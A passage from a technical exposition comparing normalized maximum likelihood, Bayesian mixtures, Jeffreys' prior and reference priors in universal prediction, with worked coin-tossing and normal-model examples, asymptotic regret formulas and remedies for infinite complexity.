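| NML | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mixture, capacity-achieving prior | 0.471 | 0.029 | 2.140 | 0.754 |
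| Mixture, uniform prior | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

For three of the predictors, the worst redundancy equals the worst regret, because their regret is highest on HH and TT, which two-headed and two-tailed coins respectively always produce. Compared with NML, the capacity-achieving mixture moves probability from HT and TH to HH and TT, which lowers the worst redundancy by about 0.16 nats but raises the worst regret by 1.22 nats.

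Giving HT so small a probability doesn't make the redundancy large, because no coin produces mixed pairs more than half the time. When the fair coin produces one, the mixture's log loss is 2.140 nats higher than that of the true distribution. The other half of the time the fair coin produces HH or TT, and the mixture's log loss is 0.633 nats lower, since it gives each of these sequences probability 0.471 instead of 0.25. The fair coin's redundancy is the average of these differences, 0.754 nats, whereas regret is calculated for each sequence separately.

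The guarantee of 0.754 holds only if a coin in the model produces the data. Merhav and Feder (1998) call this the probabilistic setting in *Universal Prediction*. If the data came from a machine that always alternates heads and tails, the capacity-achieving mixture would have its full regret of 2.140 every time.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For longer sequences, statisticians find the prior numerically. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which engineers developed for computing channel capacity. It starts from any prior that gives positive weight to every value of θ on a grid. Each round computes the mixture b and its redundancy at every grid value, and then updates the weights:

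new w(θ) ∝ w(θ) exp[D(p(· | θ)‖b)].

Weight thus moves towards the parameter values that the current mixture predicts worst. Here are the first two rounds for two tosses, on a grid of just 0, 1/2 and 1 and from equal weights:

| | Weight on each end | Weight on 1/2 | Mutual information | Worst redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.682 | 0.875 |
| After one round | 0.391 | 0.218 | 0.735 | 0.809 |
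| After two rounds | 0.417 | 0.166 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Limit | 0.441 | 0.118 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

The capacity always lies between the last two columns, so the gap between them shows how much there is still to gain.

To see why the mutual information never falls, write it as the largest value, over all conditional distributions r(θ | x), of

∫ w(θ) Σ p(x | θ) log[r(θ | x)/w(θ)] dθ.

For a given w, the best r is the posterior. For a given r, the best w is proportional to exp[Σ p(x | θ) log r(θ | x)]. Substituting the posterior for r gives the update rule, so each round maximises the same expression first over r and then over w.

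Mattingly and colleagues report that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to the global maximum once the parameter and data are on a grid. They also use a method that directly adjusts the positions and weights of a few points. Favano and colleagues found that a version of Blahut–Arimoto with movable points becomes slow when there are many tosses unless it starts from a good prior, so they first find a rough solution with the ellipsoid method and then refine it.

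### From capacity to the reference prior

According to Clarke and Ghosal, Bernardo's central insight in 1979 was that capacity has a Bayesian interpretation as the fastest average rate at which a statistician can learn from a given model. The stronger the prior opinion, the less one expects to learn from the data, so a prior that maximises expected information leaves as much as possible to learn from the data.

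For a single toss, the capacity-achieving prior puts all its probability on two-headed and two-tailed coins, which is odd for scientific use. After one head, the posterior puts all its probability on θ = 1, so a tail on any later toss has probability zero. Maximum likelihood fails in the same way after three heads. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, which covers only the one toss for which the prior was optimal.

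Bernardo's definition avoids this by imagining that the experimenter repeats the whole experiment k times, independently and with the same θ, and letting k go to infinity. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, make the idea precise for models with one continuous parameter. Write Rₖ(w) for the information expected from k repetitions. A positive, continuous function π(θ) is a reference prior, relative to a class of candidate priors, if it has two properties:

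- **Maximum missing information.** For every compact set of parameter values and every candidate prior p, the limit of Rₖ(π) − Rₖ(p) as k → ∞ is at least zero, with both priors cut down to that set and rescaled to integrate to one.
- **Permissibility.** The posterior is a proper distribution for every possible data set. In addition, for some sequence of growing compact sets that fills the parameter space, the posterior from π cut down to each set approaches the posterior from π itself, on average over the data.

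The first condition uses a difference because the expected information from k repetitions typically grows without limit, since learning a real number exactly takes infinitely many nats. The second condition is included because a reference prior may be *improper*, meaning its total weight is infinite, as when π is constant over the whole real line. Berger and colleagues consider the first condition much more important. They usually consider only strictly positive, continuous priors, because they don't believe an objective prior could rule out parts of the parameter space. This restriction excludes two-point and three-point priors from the start.

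They also derive a formula. Choose almost any starting prior, compute its posterior after k repetitions, and let

fₖ(θ) = exp{expected log posterior density at θ, when θ is true}.

If the data consist of k repetitions of the experiment, one round of Blahut–Arimoto turns the starting prior into fₖ(θ), up to a constant factor. Under mild conditions, the reference prior is the limit of fₖ(θ)/fₖ(θ₀) as k → ∞, where θ₀ is any fixed interior value. One round is enough in the limit because the starting prior has less and less effect on the posterior as k grows.

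For the coin, the limit is Jeffreys' prior. The formula can also work where Jeffreys' does not. In one of the paper's examples, the data follow a triangular density between 0 and 1, with its peak at the unknown θ. The usual formula for Fisher information gives a negative number here, so Jeffreys' prior does not exist. Berger and colleagues simulated 2,500 samples of 2,000 observations at each of thirteen values of θ, and the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density fitted the results almost perfectly. They offer only a heuristic argument that it is the exact answer.

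### Why take the limit?

Bernardo insists that the limit is an essential part of the concept, not just a computational convenience. Missing information is the distance between prior knowledge and *perfect* knowledge of the parameter, and we could reach perfect knowledge only by repeating the experiment without limit. A finite experiment instead measures how much we can learn from one particular data set.

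The difference is visible even when the parameter has finitely many possible values. Suppose we know that a coin has θ = 0, 1/2 or 1. For two tosses, the capacity-achieving weights are 0.441, 0.118 and 0.441, because the fair coin often produces the same data as one of the others. Ten tosses nearly always identify the coin, and the weights become 0.335, 0.331 and 0.335. In the limit of unlimited tosses, they are equal. Bernardo proves that the reference prior is uniform for any finite set of distinguishable distributions if there is no other prior information.

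Taking the limit has a second advantage, which is that the prior no longer depends on how much data the scientist plans to collect. Berger and colleagues show that the reference prior for n independent observations is the same as the prior for one. Their proof assumes that n times as many observations carry n times as much expected information, which is false. With a uniform prior, one toss of a coin gives 0.193 nats and two give 0.330, less than twice as much. The theorem still holds, because k repetitions of an n-toss experiment are nk tosses, so both priors maximise information in the same limit. For dependent observations, such as time series, the reference prior may still vary with the sample size.

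Mattingly and colleagues object that real experiments produce only finite data. They mention John Kerrich, who tossed a coin only 10,000 times during five years of internment. With unlimited data, one could learn any number of parameters perfectly, which would justify an arbitrarily complicated model. The choice among smooth priors also wouldn't matter, since they would all lead to the same posterior. They therefore use the prior that is optimal for the amount of data actually available.

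The objection has some merit for a forecaster who knows the horizon and trusts the model, because Jeffreys' prior has a higher worst-case redundancy than the capacity-achieving prior. But the capacity-achieving prior depends on the horizon, and with two tosses it assigns a much lower probability than Jeffreys' prior to getting one head and one tail.

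## Why do both lead to Jeffreys' prior when data are plentiful?

For two coin tosses, NML, the capacity-achieving mixture and the mixture with Jeffreys' prior give three different forecasts. The differences shrink as the number of observations n grows, and Jeffreys' prior comes close to solving both minimax problems. With many observations, the likelihood looks like a bell curve around the best-fitting parameter value, and Fisher information determines its width.

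### The regret of a Bayesian mixture

Suppose n tosses contain h heads and t tails, with plenty of both. The best-fitting parameter is θ̂ = h/n. The log likelihood has zero slope there, and its second derivative, −[h/θ̂² + t/(1 − θ̂)²], equals −nI(θ̂). Near the peak, then,

log p(x | θ) ≈ log m(x) − ½ n I(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²,

where m(x) is again the hindsight fit. This is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(nI(θ̂)), which is 0.05 for 50 heads in 100 tosses. A smooth prior density w hardly changes over so short a stretch, so we can replace it by its value at θ̂. The area under exp[−½nI(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²] is √(2π/(nI(θ̂))), so the mixture probability is

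b(x) ≈ m(x) w(θ̂) √(2π/(nI(θ̂))).

This is Laplace's method for approximating integrals. The regret of the mixture is log[m(x)/b(x)]. With d parameters instead of one, the same steps give

regret ≈ (d/2) log(n/2π) + log[√det I(θ̂) / w(θ̂)].

Among smooth, positive priors, the choice of prior affects only the second term, which does not grow with n. The table compares the formula with exact values, in nats, for 100 tosses.

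| Heads | Uniform prior, exact | Uniform prior, formula | Jeffreys' prior, exact | Jeffreys' prior, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.084 | 2.077 | 2.531 | 2.528 |
| 10 | 2.589 | 2.588 | 2.534 | 2.528 |
| 2 | 3.318 | 3.350 | 2.550 | 2.528 |

Under the uniform prior, regret rises as heads become rarer, while under Jeffreys' prior it hardly changes. Coins with small θ are easier to tell apart, so the uniform prior's weight there is divided among more distinguishable coins, leaving less for each.

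To minimise the worst-case regret, we choose the prior density w that minimises the largest value of √det I(θ)/w(θ). Let J be the integral of √det I(θ) over the parameter range. The density √det I(θ)/J is Jeffreys' prior, and it makes the second term equal to log J everywhere. Any other continuous density is lower than Jeffreys' prior somewhere, because both integrate to one, and its regret is higher there. The same argument proved Shtarkov's theorem, but for sequences instead of parameters.

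### The same value without a prior

NML has no prior, but its regret tends to the same value. For the coin, group the sequences by their number of heads. The hindsight fits in the group with h heads add up to the probability that a coin with θ = h/n lands heads exactly h times in n tosses. By the central limit theorem the number of heads is roughly normal with variance nθ(1 − θ), so this probability is about 1/√(2πnθ(1 − θ)), or √(I(θ)/(2πn)). The possible values of h/n are 1/n apart, so adding up the groups amounts to multiplying by n and integrating over θ:

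C ≈ n ∫ √(I(θ)/(2πn)) dθ = √(n/2π) J.

Rissanen derived the general result in 1996, on the main condition that maximum likelihood estimates satisfy the central limit theorem:

minimax regret = (d/2) log(n/2π) + log J + a term that vanishes as n grows.

For the coin, J = π. With 100 tosses, the leading term of the Shtarkov sum is √(100/2π) × π ≈ 12.5, and the exact sum is 13.2. Their logarithms are 2.528 and 2.581 nats. The exact sum exceeds the leading term by about 2/3 at every large n, so the error in the logarithm shrinks like 1/√n. *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020) gives an error of the same order for any finite number of outcomes. More parameters make the approximation worse. For 100 rolls of a six-sided die, J is π³/2, the leading term is about 15,670 and the exact sum is about 23,890, so the logarithms differ by 0.42 nats.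 *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) develops a method for calculating any number of correction terms.

The formula also extends the interpretation of the Shtarkov sum as a count of distinguishable distributions. If we relabel coins by φ = 2 arcsin √θ, the Fisher information is 1 everywhere and φ runs from 0 to π. So J is the length of the model on a scale where equal steps are equally easy to detect. The formula divides this length into cells of width √(2π/n), and Jeffreys' prior gives every cell the same weight. At n = 100, there are about 12.5 cells of width 0.25.

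In their 1998 survey, Barron and colleagues point out that NML itself has this property. Under NML, the fraction of heads approximately follows the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, except near 0 and 1. With 100 tosses, NML makes 10 heads 1.66 times as probable as 50 heads, and the density of Jeffreys' prior is 1.67 times as high at 0.1 as at 0.5.

### The redundancy of a Bayesian mixture

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that the redundancy of a mixture is (d/2) log n plus a constant. In full, the result is

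redundancy at θ ≈ (d/2) log(n/2πe) + log[√det I(θ) / w(θ)].

The prior enters exactly as it does in the regret, so the same argument leads to Jeffreys' prior. In 1994 Clarke and Barron proved that the minimax redundancy is

(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log J + a vanishing term,

provided that θ stays in a closed and bounded set inside the parameter range. According to *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, they also proved that only Jeffreys' prior attains this value. That applies to a single smooth prior used for all large n. The capacity-achieving prior for each particular number of tosses is different, but its advantage in worst-case redundancy vanishes in the limit if θ stays in such a set.

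Averaging the redundancy over the prior gives the expected information R(w):

R(w) ≈ (d/2) log(n/2πe) + log J − D(w‖w_J),

where w_J is Jeffreys' prior. So a smooth prior falls short of the maximum by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from Jeffreys' prior. The uniform prior for the coin falls short by log π − 1 ≈ 0.145 nats. This is also why Bernardo's limit of unlimited repetitions leads to Jeffreys' prior when all the parameters together are the quantity of interest. If only some of them matter, Bernardo's procedure handles the others in separate stages and can give a different prior.

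### Why the two values differ by d/2

The minimax regret exceeds the minimax redundancy by (d/2) log e, or d/2 nats. This is because regret compares the predictor with the fitted parameter, while redundancy compares it with the true one, and fitting d parameters raises the log likelihood by d/2 nats on average.

For one parameter, under the bell-curve approximation, the log likelihood of the fitted value exceeds that of the true value by ½nI(θ)(θ̂ − θ)². The variance of θ̂ is about 1/(nI(θ)), so the expected difference is about ½. Each further parameter adds another ½. The exact figure for 100 tosses of a fair coin is 0.503. The difference arises because the fitted value follows chance variation in the sample, while the true value is fixed.

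Takeuchi and Barron report a third minimax value. They take expectations under a true parameter, as in redundancy, but compare the predictor with the fitted parameter, as in regret. The value is (d/2) log(n/2π) + log J, the same as for the worst sequence, so the difference between a worst case and an average does not explain the gap between redundancy and regret.

One can also move gradually from one problem to the other. Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú (2017), in *Minimax Rényi Redundancy*, score a predictor q by

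(1/λ) log E[(p(x | θ)/q(x))^λ],

where the expectation is over data from the true θ and λ measures aversion to risk. As λ approaches zero this becomes redundancy. As λ goes to infinity the score depends only on the largest ratio, and the problem becomes minimax regret. For data with finitely many possible outcomes, the minimax value is

(d/2) log(n/2π) + log J − (d/2λ) log(1 + λ),

again up to a vanishing term. The last term goes from d/2 down to zero as λ increases, and J stays the same throughout. Twice the gain from fitting has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and taking the expectation of the exponential of −λ times the gain produces exactly this correction.

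### Trouble at the boundary

Laplace's method approximates the likelihood by a bell curve, which must fit inside the parameter range. If all n tosses are heads, the likelihood θⁿ, where θ is the probability of heads, is still increasing at θ = 1. The Jeffreys mixture gives this sequence probability of about 1/√(πn), so its regret is ½ log(πn). The minimax regret is about ½ log(πn/2). The excess of ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats, remains however long the sequence is. It is larger when there are more possible outcomes, and for a six-sided die that always shows the same face it is five times as large, or 1.73 nats.

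Under Jeffreys' prior, redundancy also exceeds its minimax value for a coin that always lands heads. It equals the regret on all heads, ½ log(πn), which is ½ log(2e) ≈ 0.847 nats above the minimax value. Jeffreys' density is infinite at 0 and 1, but it still puts too little weight near them to reach the minimax value there.

Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, determined the best constant for the full range of parameters. They correct Jeffreys' prior by moving a fraction ε of its weight to two points, half to θ = 1/n and half to θ = 1 − 1/n. A coin with θ = 1 − 1/n lands heads in all n tosses with probability of about 1/e, so this point adds about ε/(2e) to the mixture's probability for that sequence, far more than the 1/√(πn) from Jeffreys' prior. The correction adds −log(1 − ε) to the regret on ordinary sequences, so ε must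 shrink as n grows, and Xie and Barron proposed ε = n^(−1/8).

This choice works in the limit, but very slowly. At n = 100, ε is 0.56, and the cure is worse than the problem. Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, obtained much better results by choosing ε numerically for each n. They also proved that a simpler prior is enough. For the coin it is Beta(α, α) with

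α = ½ − (log 2)/(2 log n),

which is about 0.425 for 100 tosses. The table gives regrets in nats for that number of tosses.

| Predictor | Regret on 100 heads | Regret on 50 heads | Worst regret above minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 2.581 | 2.581 | 0 |
| Uniform prior | 4.615 | 2.084 | 2.03 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 2.876 | 2.531 | 0.30 |
| Xie–Barron prior, ε = 0.56 | 2.059 | 3.357 | 0.78 |
| Beta prior, α = 0.425 | 2.585 | 2.645 | 0.06 |

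Both repairs depend on the horizon, the total number of tosses, and this may be unavoidable. When a long sequence of n tosses opens with √n heads, NML designed for n tosses gives that opening about 1/√2 times the probability that NML designed for √n tosses gives it. A horizon-free predictor, which doesn't use the total, can't match both. Watanabe and colleagues use this to prove that if a horizon-free predictor for the coin keeps its regret at or below the minimax value on every sequence, up to vanishing terms, then its regret must fall nearly ½ log 2 below that value on some sequences. They conjecture that no horizon-free predictor can meet the upper limit. A reference prior for coin tossing is horizon-free by design, so it can't include either repair.

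A different problem arises at the edge when the analyst restricts the range of θ. If θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and exactly 60% of tosses are heads, the bell curve peaks at the edge and half of it lies outside the range. The mixture then assigns the data half as much probability, and its regret rises by log 2. Takeuchi and Barron correct for this by dividing Jeffreys' density by the share of the bell curve that falls inside the range. That share is about ½ at the edge and close to 1 a few multiples of 1/√n away, so the correction roughly doubles the density near the edge and barely changes it elsewhere. They smooth the correction slightly so that the prior does not change too abruptly for Laplace's method.

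### Models outside the exponential family

The coin has a convenient property that many models lack. The curvature of its log likelihood at the peak depends on the data only through θ̂. In general, Laplace's method uses the *observed* Fisher information, which is minus the second derivative of the log likelihood of the actual data, divided by n. Jeffreys' prior uses its expected value. If they differ, the regret of the Jeffreys mixture becomes

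(d/2) log(n/2π) + log J + ½ log[det observed information / det expected information],

with both evaluated at θ̂.

The two always agree in an *exponential family*, a model in which, for a suitable parameter θ, the log likelihood of an observation x is θ·T(x) − ψ(θ) plus a term that doesn't depend on θ. The only term that contains both x and θ is linear in θ, so the second derivative with respect to θ doesn't depend on the data. The standard models for coin flips and dice rolls are exponential families, as are the normal and Poisson distributions.

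A small change to the coin takes it outside the class. Suppose that we toss a fair coin before each toss of the unknown coin, and see the unknown coin's result if the fair coin lands heads and a blank if it lands tails. Each observation is then heads with probability θ/2, tails with probability (1 − θ)/2 and blank with probability 1/2. Jeffreys' prior is still Beta(1/2, 1/2), and J is π/√2. The expected information is half that of an ordinary toss, because half the observations are blank on average. But if a particular sequence has no blanks, the observed information is twice the expected information, and the regret of the Jeffreys mixture is higher by ½ log 2.

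No other prior on θ removes the excess. On sequences without blanks, the hindsight fit and the mixture probability are both 2^(−n) times what they would be for ordinary coin tosses. This factor cancels in the regret, so the worst regret of any mixture is at least the minimax regret for n ordinary tosses, which is 2.581 nats for 100 observations. The minimax regret of the model with blanks, which NML attains, is only 2.255 nats, because most sequences contain many blanks and so have fewer tosses to fit in hindsight.

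Someone who trusts the model has little reason to worry about this problem, since 100 observations without a blank have probability 2^(−100) under every θ. Redundancy averages over data from the model, so such sequences have a negligible effect on it, but worst-case regret counts them in full.

Takeuchi and Barron's solution is to enlarge the model. They multiply each distribution by an exponential factor that favours sequences whose observed information is unusually high or low, then rescale the result to total one. A new parameter β controls the strength of this factor, and β = 0 gives the original model. They put a small fraction of the prior weight, n^(−r) for some positive r, on the enlarged model and leave the rest on the original model with a version of Jeffreys' prior.

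For models like the one with blanks, which are curved surfaces inside a larger exponential family, they give the small prior weight to that larger family instead. Here it consists of all three-sided dice, whatever their probability of a blank. Compared with a die in the model, one with blank probability 0.1 and the rest divided in the same proportions makes 100 observations without blanks 1.8¹⁰⁰ times more probable, a factor of about 3 × 10²⁵. As n grows, such exponential gains outweigh the small prior weight, and the regret on these sequences becomes negative. On sequences where observed and expected information nearly agree, the main part of the prior controls the regret, and the regret added by diverting weight from it vanishes.

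Under regularity conditions, the enlarged mixture attains the minimax regret in the limit when the best-fitting parameters lie in a closed and bounded set inside the parameter range. It is still Bayesian in form, but its prior gives some weight to distributions that the analyst had ruled out. Exponential families don't need this enlargement, and neither do Markov chains of a fixed order, whose observed and expected information agree in the limit.

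### When the two approaches are equivalent

NML and Bayesian mixtures agree in the leading term of their regret for almost any prior, so this weakest form of agreement is no special argument for Jeffreys' prior. Grünwald and Roos state that in regular models, NML and every mixture with a continuous, positive prior have a regret of (d/2) log n plus a bounded amount on sufficiently regular data. A uniform prior satisfies this for the coin as long as the fraction of heads stays away from 0 and 1. On all-heads data its regret is log(n + 1), which grows twice as fast as (1/2) log n.

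Agreement in the constant is more demanding. It holds for a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, independent observations and a finite J, if the following conditions are met:

- **For redundancy:** the true parameter stays in a closed and bounded set inside the parameter range. The worst redundancy of the Jeffreys mixture then approaches the minimax redundancy.
- **For regret:** the best-fitting parameter stays in such a set, and the model is an exponential family. The worst regret of the Jeffreys mixture, with its density corrected at the edges of the set, then approaches that of NML.

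When both conditions hold, the two minimax values differ by d/2 and their optimal priors agree in the limit. Otherwise, a mixture can often still reach the right constant, but only with extra weight at the boundary or outside the model. Harremoës (2013) cautions in *Extendable MDL* that applications seldom suggest a natural way to restrict the parameters, and that without a restriction J is usually infinite, a case that requires separate treatment.

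Even where the constants agree, the Jeffreys mixture and NML can give a particular sequence different probabilities. Barron and colleagues show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions goes to zero, but that the ratio of these probabilities may not approach one. For 100 coin tosses, the divergence of the mixture from NML is only about 0.006 nats. Yet the mixture gives the all-heads sequence 0.74 times the probability that NML gives it, and this ratio falls towards 0.71 as the number of tosses grows.

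Merhav and Feder's theorem limits how far a rival can improve on the minimax redundancy for most parameter values. Barron and colleagues use Markov's inequality to give a similar limit for the log loss on individual sequences. If θ is drawn from Jeffreys' prior and the data are then drawn from θ, the expected ratio of any rival predictor q's probability to the Jeffreys mixture's is at most one. The chance that q's log loss is more than 6 nats below the mixture's is therefore at most e^(−6). This chance is an average over θ, so the parameter values for which it exceeds e^(−3), about 5%, have a total Jeffreys weight of at most 5%.

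## What if the complexity is infinite or the model is irregular?

For the coin, the Shtarkov sum is finite and Jeffreys' prior integrates to one. Many common models have neither property, and in others, such as neural networks, the Fisher information matrix is singular at some parameter values.

### A normal mean without bounds

Suppose that n measurements come from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ and unknown mean μ. For continuous data, densities replace probabilities, and an integral replaces the Shtarkov sum. The best-fitting μ is the sample average x̄, so we can group data sets by their average, as we grouped coin sequences by their number of heads. The hindsight fits of the data sets with average x̄ integrate to √n/(σ√(2π)), the peak height of the bell curve for the average. This height is the same for every x̄, so the integral over all averages is infinite and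 NML does not exist.

Jeffreys' prior has the same problem. The Fisher information is 1/σ² at every μ, so the prior is flat over the whole real line and its total weight is infinite. The capacity is also infinite, because there are infinitely many means far enough apart to distinguish from the data.

If we admit only data sets whose average lies between −K and K, the complexity is finite:

log[2K√n/(σ√(2π))].

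For 100 measurements with σ = 1, the normal mean's complexity is 4.38 nats with K = 10 and 8.98 nats with K = 1,000. Grünwald and Roos find such restrictions unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries. But if an analyst knows a parameter's range, the dependence on K is reasonable. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* studies a model with infinitely many coefficients, each with a known bound r on its size. A coefficient that influences n predictions adds ½ log(1 + nr²) to the paper's upper bound on the minimax redundancy. When nr² is large, this is about log(r√n), which grows with r just as the normal mean's complexity grows with K. When nr² is small, the coefficient adds almost nothing to the bound.

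According to Grünwald and Roos, the Shtarkov integral diverges for nearly every standard model whose observations have no upper or lower limit. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* examines two models for counts, the Poisson and the geometric, which both have infinite complexity. The infinities don't cancel when we compare the models, because the difference in complexity grows as we raise the limit on their means. If both means can be at most M, the integral of the square root of the Fisher information is 2√M for the Poisson and 2 arsinh(√M) for the geometric. The Poisson model's complexity is then higher by about 1.2 nats when M = 100 and 2.9 nats when M = 10,000.

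*Minimum message length inference of the Poisson and geometric models* (2017) reviews several remedies. The simplest is to drop the infinite term, which leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the log loss of the hindsight fit plus (d/2) log n. But the Poisson and geometric models each have one parameter, so BIC picks the one with the higher maximised likelihood and does not correct for the Poisson model's greater flexibility.

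### What the remedies cost

A sender can choose K after seeing the data and transmit it first, which Grünwald calls meta-two-part coding. For example, K can be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probability 1/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th value. The sender uses the smallest K whose range includes the average. Every data set then has finite regret, but the regret grows without limit as the average moves away from zero.

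A *luckiness function* v(θ) makes this trade-off without a separate message. It is a non-negative weight on the parameter, and it changes NML to

q(x) = max over θ of [p(x | θ) v(θ)] / C(v),

where C(v) is the integral of the numerator over all data sets. The proof of Shtarkov's theorem carries over, so this distribution minimises the worst case of

log max over θ of [p(x | θ) v(θ)] − log q(x).

Its ordinary regret is about log C(v) − log v(θ̂), where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter. The forecaster is "lucky" if θ̂ falls where v is large, because the regret is smaller there, and accepts more regret elsewhere. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) points out that restricting the parameter to a permitted set is the special case where v is 1 inside the set and 0 outside.

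*Conditional NML* excludes the first few observations from the guarantee. The forecaster looks at them and then minimises the worst-case regret on the rest, relative to the best fit to all the data. For the normal mean, one observation is enough. If we count only what the later observations add to the log loss of the best fit, the regret is ½ log n on every data set. Some models need more than one observation. If σ is also unknown, for example, we need two different values, because an arbitrarily narrow bell curve can fit a single point.

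The table gives the regret in nats for 100 measurements with σ = 1.

| Remedy | Average 0 | Average 10 | Average 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average restricted to [−10, 10] | 4.38 | 4.38 | infinite |
| K transmitted first | 2.77 | 8.25 | 11.21 |
| Luckiness function exp(−μ²/200) | 4.61 | 5.11 | 54.60 |
| Luckiness function 1/(1 + μ²) | 2.53 | 7.15 | 11.74 |
| Conditional NML, first measurement excluded | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

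A luckiness function that falls off slowly limits the regret when the average is far from zero. Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant v if the complexity is finite and the analyst has no preference. Otherwise they favour conditional NML, which also uses a luckiness function, with v(θ) equal to the probability density of the initial data under θ.

### Luckiness functions as priors

Luckiness functions play the same part in NML as priors do in a Bayesian mixture. For large n and smooth v,

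log C(v) ≈ (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ v(θ) √det I(θ) dθ.

Grünwald and Roos credit the general result to Suzuki and Yamanishi in 2018. Subtracting log v(θ̂) gives the regret of NML with luckiness. It equals the regret that Laplace's method gave for a Bayesian mixture if the mixture's prior satisfies

w(θ) ∝ v(θ) √det I(θ).

The luckiness function thus reweights Jeffreys' prior. Conversely, dividing any smooth prior by √det I gives its luckiness function. For the coin's uniform prior this is √(θ(1 − θ)), which is largest at θ = 1/2, so that prior does best on balanced sequences. For the normal mean, the luckiness function exp(−μ²/200) corresponds to a normal prior with standard deviation 10, and the match is exact for every n.

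The match depends slightly on how one defines luckiness. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (2018) multiplies the hindsight fit by v at the maximum likelihood estimate, instead of maximising the product of the likelihood and v. In the normal example, this changes C(v) from 100.005 to 100.

Grünwald and Roos interpret the prior and v differently, despite the formal match. Someone who assigns a high prior density to a parameter value believes that the parameter is probably near that value, or at least that it is best to predict as if it were, whereas someone who chooses a high v there may only want to predict well from few data if the best fit turns out to be there.

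### When improper priors work

A Bayesian can often use the flat prior on μ even though it is improper. If μ is uniform between −K and K, the density is 1/(2K), and this constant cancels when we calculate the posterior. As K grows, the posterior after one measurement x₁ approaches a normal distribution with mean x₁ and standard deviation σ. With the flat prior, the forecasts after x₁ are exactly the same as those of conditional NML, which is true for only some models.

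Berger and colleagues justify improper priors in a similar way. They argue that real parameters always have bounds, but that these bounds are often large and hard to specify. This is why they require a reference prior to be permissible.

An example from Fraser, Monette and Ng shows how a flat prior can fail this requirement. The parameter θ is a positive whole number, and the observation x is θ/2 (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1, each with probability 1/3. (For θ = 1, the first value is 1 instead of 0.) If x = 10, θ must be 5, 20 or 21. The flat prior makes these equally probable, so the set {2x, 2x + 1}, here {20, 21}, has posterior probability 2/3. But the set contains the true θ only when x is the smallest of its three possible values, which has probability 1/3. For each fixed x, the posteriors from bounded flat priors converge to the posterior from the unbounded one, but permissibility also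 requires the average discrepancy over x to go to zero, and it does not. The prior 1/θ meets this requirement, and for x = 10 it gives the set probability 0.33.

In some models, no amount of initial data helps. Berger and colleagues consider observations that each have an equal chance of coming from a normal distribution with mean θ or one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. However large θ is, the likelihood stays above a positive constant, since all the data might have come from the second distribution. The posterior from Jeffreys' prior is therefore improper at every sample size. Conditional NML also fails, because setting θ equal to the next observation keeps the hindsight fit above a positive constant wherever that observation falls, so the integral diverges. For this model, the analyst needs a bound, a proper prior or a luckiness function that falls off quickly enough.

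### Reference priors for one parameter of interest

When all the parameters are of interest, Jeffreys' prior can remain the reference prior even as the number of parameters grows with the sample size n. Clarke and Ghosal prove this for independent normal means if the number grows more slowly than about n^(1/3), and for multinomial models if it grows more slowly than about n^(1/9).

But scientists often want to learn about one quantity, and the other parameters are a nuisance. *Objective Priors* (2011) lists the Neyman–Scott problem among the failures of Jeffreys' prior in this situation. Suppose we measure each of k objects twice with the same instrument. Each object has its own unknown mean, and we want to know the instrument's variance σ². Jeffreys' prior is proportional to σ^(−(k+1)). As k grows, the posterior for the variance concentrates on half its true value, so measuring more objects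 makes us more certain of a wrong answer. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior concentrates on the true value.

Berger and Bernardo's solution is to maximise the missing information in stages:

1. Fix the parameter of interest and find the reference prior for the nuisance parameter given that value.
2. Average the model's distributions with this conditional prior, which leaves a model with only the parameter of interest.
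3. Find the reference prior for that model and multiply it by the conditional prior.

If the conditional prior is improper, they carry out these steps on growing bounded sets and take the limit.

For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ, with zeros off the diagonal. Jeffreys' prior is therefore proportional to 1/σ². If σ is the parameter of interest, the reference prior for μ given σ is flat, with density 1/(2K) on a bounded set from −K to K. After we average over μ, the information about σ is still essentially 2/σ², which gives a prior for σ proportional to 1/σ. Multiplying the two gives a joint reference prior proportional to 1/σ, and starting with μ as the parameter of interest leads to the same prior.

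Jeffreys' joint prior has an extra factor of 1/σ because it gives more weight to small σ, where more means can be told apart. The staged construction removes this factor by rescaling the conditional prior for μ to total one at every σ.

With two measurements, the 95% posterior interval for μ contains the true mean 80% of the time under Jeffreys' prior and exactly 95% under the reference prior.

NML does not distinguish between parameters of interest and nuisance parameters either. After two different measurements, conditional NML makes the same forecasts as Jeffreys' prior, and its 95% interval for the third measurement again has only 80% coverage. The reference prior's expected log loss on the third measurement is 0.24 nats lower, whatever μ and σ are. Over a long sequence, the total difference approaches 0.41 nats. But conditional NML's worst-case regret on the third measurement is 0.45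 nats lower. The reference prior does worst if the third measurement equals the average of the first two, because its forecast is more spread out. In this model, conditional NML and the reference prior continue to differ however much data arrives.

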